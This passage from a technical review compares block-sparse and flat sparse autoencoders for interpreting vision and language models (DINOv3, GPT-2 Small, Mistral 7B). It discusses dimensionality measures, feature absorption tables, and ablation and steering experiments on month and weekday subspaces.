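They also measured how many of its dimensions each block uses, and concluded that features in DINOv3 are about three-dimensional on average. Their main measure is the stable rank, $\sum_j v_j^2 / v_1^2$, where $v_1 \geq v_2 \geq \dots$ are the variances of the block's coordinates along its principal axes. The average stable rank levelled off between two and four, even for blocks of width 16.

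This conclusion depends on the measure. The effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the variances, was about 60% to 66% of the width at $b = 16$ for the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, or roughly ten dimensions. The two measures can differ this much on the same block. For example, if each principal axis has 80% of the variance of the one before, a block of width 16 has a stable rank of 2.8 and an effective rank of 10.7. The stable rank counts only directions that are nearly as strong as the strongest one, so a feature with a stable rank of three may not fit into a three-dimensional block.

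Some neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, each respond to curves of a particular orientation, and the latents of flat autoencoders divide up the orientations in the same way. But Fel and colleagues found a single Grassmannian block of width 16 that is active for every orientation. As a synthetic curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed loop, which they split into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three waves carry 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

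Any closed loop can be written as a sum of waves, so they checked that the higher waves were not an artefact by feeding the same block an input with only the first wave plus noise of matching strength. The second and third waves then each carried about 0.04% of the variance, hundreds of times less than in the real block. The second wave is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which may explain why some neurons in the network do not distinguish between the two.

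Each wave takes up a plane, so six dimensions are needed to hold 89% of the variance of this one-dimensional loop. If the variance in each plane is spread evenly, the stable rank is only 2.3. A block of width three would have kept the basic circle and lost most of the rest. The wide block also distorts the shape somewhat, since the first wave carries only 44% of the variance in the network's raw response to the curves.

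To find a block in DINOv3 that follows a physical quantity they could control, they rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving the light source. The length of one block followed the amount of light reaching the object, for every object and sun height. Another block followed the amount of shadow.

### SASA on GPT-2

The most detailed evidence on language models is Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2 Small, where every autoencoder had 24,576 atoms and a budget of 120 active coordinates. For each measure, the table gives the best result from the three flat autoencoders (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka).

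| Measure | SASA | Best flat autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved next-token performance | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Family absorption, average (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Family absorption, complete (lower is better) | 10.9% | 25.0% |
| First-letter absorption, average (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automated explanation score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

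The first row gives GPT-2's prediction loss when reconstructions replace its activations, scaled so that the original activations score 100% and zeros score 0%. SASA scores 1.3 percentage points below 100%, a shortfall three to four times that of the flat autoencoders. It also scores lower on automated explanation, a test that favours narrow latents.

The comparison was not fully matched, because SASA used normalised activations and a learning rate that increased gradually at the start of training, and the flat autoencoders used neither. These differences could have affected the results in any row, in either direction.

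SASA's advantage on the first-letter test, which checks whether the latents for "starts with S", for example, fire on all such words, is also less stable than it appears in the table. With half as many atoms, TopK had lower average absorption than SASA at 60 and 120 active coordinates. With the full 24,576 atoms and 60 active coordinates, BatchTopK had slightly lower absorption than SASA, at 9.1% compared with 10.7%.

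### Is it the subspace or the smaller number of units?

On concept families such as weekdays and colours, SASA's average absorption was lower than that of every flat autoencoder at each dictionary size and each number of active coordinates from 60 to 240. But SASA also has far fewer active units. With 120 active coordinates, it has 20 active blocks, compared with 120 active latents in a flat autoencoder. Absorption happens when other units take over part of a feature, which may be less likely when fewer units are active. Dalili and Mahdavi varied the block width on dictionaries with 12,288 atoms, so we can compare autoencoders with equal numbers of active units. The table shows the average family absorption of these autoencoders.

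| Active units | Flat, best of three | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 6 | Width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | | | | 7.9% | |
| 10 | | | | 5.5% | |
| 15 | | 19.3% | 28.1% | | 5.1% |
| 20 | | | | 25.5% | |
| 30 | 26.5% | 29.2% | 36.0% | | 50.5% |
| 40 | | | | 36.6% | |
| 60 | 43.4% | 51.4% | 57.4% | | |
| 120 | 49.7% | 78.9% | | | |

Absorption rises with the number of active units in nearly every column, and wider blocks are not consistently better in any row. With 30 or more active units, the best flat autoencoder does at least as well as the blocks. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 30 active latents has about the same absorption as SASA with 20 blocks of width six (26.5% versus 25.5%) and preserves slightly more of GPT-2's performance (98.7% versus 98.5%). The Matryoshka absorption figure has a standard deviation of 13 points across training runs. Even so, the table suggests that much of the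 reduction in family absorption comes from having fewer active units and would not require subspaces.

Blocks have a clearer advantage in identifying the family member. For the same two autoencoders, a classifier that used at most six atoms per family identified the member in 78.2% of cases with SASA and 52.7% with Matryoshka. With up to 24 atoms, SASA reached 95.7% and Matryoshka stayed at 52.7%. The rule for choosing latents puts flat autoencoders at a disadvantage here too, and the gap narrows when more coordinates are active. With 240 active coordinates and at most six atoms per family, SASA scored 68.0% and TopK 65.8%.

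### What the learned blocks contain

In both language models, a single block often covers a whole subject area. One block in GPT-2 responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six dimensions. Another covers sports, championships and awards, and a block in Mistral 7B covers cities, countries and continents. These may be broad features with internal structure, or several features that share a block because this saves atoms or active blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi do not test the blocks for irreducibility, and a natural next step would be to apply the separability and mixture indices of Engels and colleagues. If the weekday and month circles are separate features, the time block spans the right subspace but wrongly groups them together.

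The blocks overlap about as much as random ones. Among the 500 most active blocks in a smaller GPT-2 dictionary, the median pair had a largest cosine of 0.13, close to the 0.15 typical of random six-dimensional subspaces. But 0.16% of pairs, or about 200, had a cosine above 0.5, which random pairs would almost never reach, so some features may still be spread over two or more blocks. In Mistral 7B, eight blocks respond selectively to month names. Two of them carry 67% of the activity, and one of those two contains the complete ring of months.

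To test whether Mistral uses these subspaces, Dalili and Mahdavi removed them from its activations. Each prompt named a month or weekday and then repeated the sentence up to that word, so that the model would normally repeat the name. Removing the month block's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, and removing the weekday block's subspace lowered the probability of a weekday name from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing a random subspace of the same width changed nothing. The model therefore depends on these subspaces, although it can still produce the right kind of word almost half the time from other information.

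They also added a fixed vector from the block to prompts that mentioned an unrelated object, which raised the probability of a month name from 5.6% to 78.7%. Because the vector was the same each time, this shows that the block can make the model predict a month, but it doesn't show that moving within the block selects a particular month. Fel and colleagues moved within blocks in the image generator SDXL. Setting a block to different points on its manifold produced different kinds of pretzels, hats and cups of coffee. They present these images as examples and don't compare the results numerically with steering by single latents.

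### Outside checks and the case of language

The teams that designed the block methods made all of these measurements. The closest thing to an independent check is that two teams obtained good recovery on synthetic data with nearly the same method, since the vanilla featurizer works almost like SASA without the nuclear norm. In their survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues list SASA among the designs that go beyond single directions, and they insist on evaluating recovery, reconstruction and the preservation of the model's behaviour separately. The GPT-2 results illustrate why. There, SASA is better at keeping the members of a family distinguishable in one unit but worse at preserving the model's predictions.

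Fel and colleagues tested their featurizers on vision models. They suspect that applying block sparsity directly to text or video would be a mismatch, as single directions are for manifolds, because the structure in those data may be hierarchical, overlapping or spread over time. A block autoencoder treats a music feature and a jazz feature as two unrelated blocks, each of which counts separately toward the number of active blocks, and its objective doesn't take into account that jazz never occurs without music.
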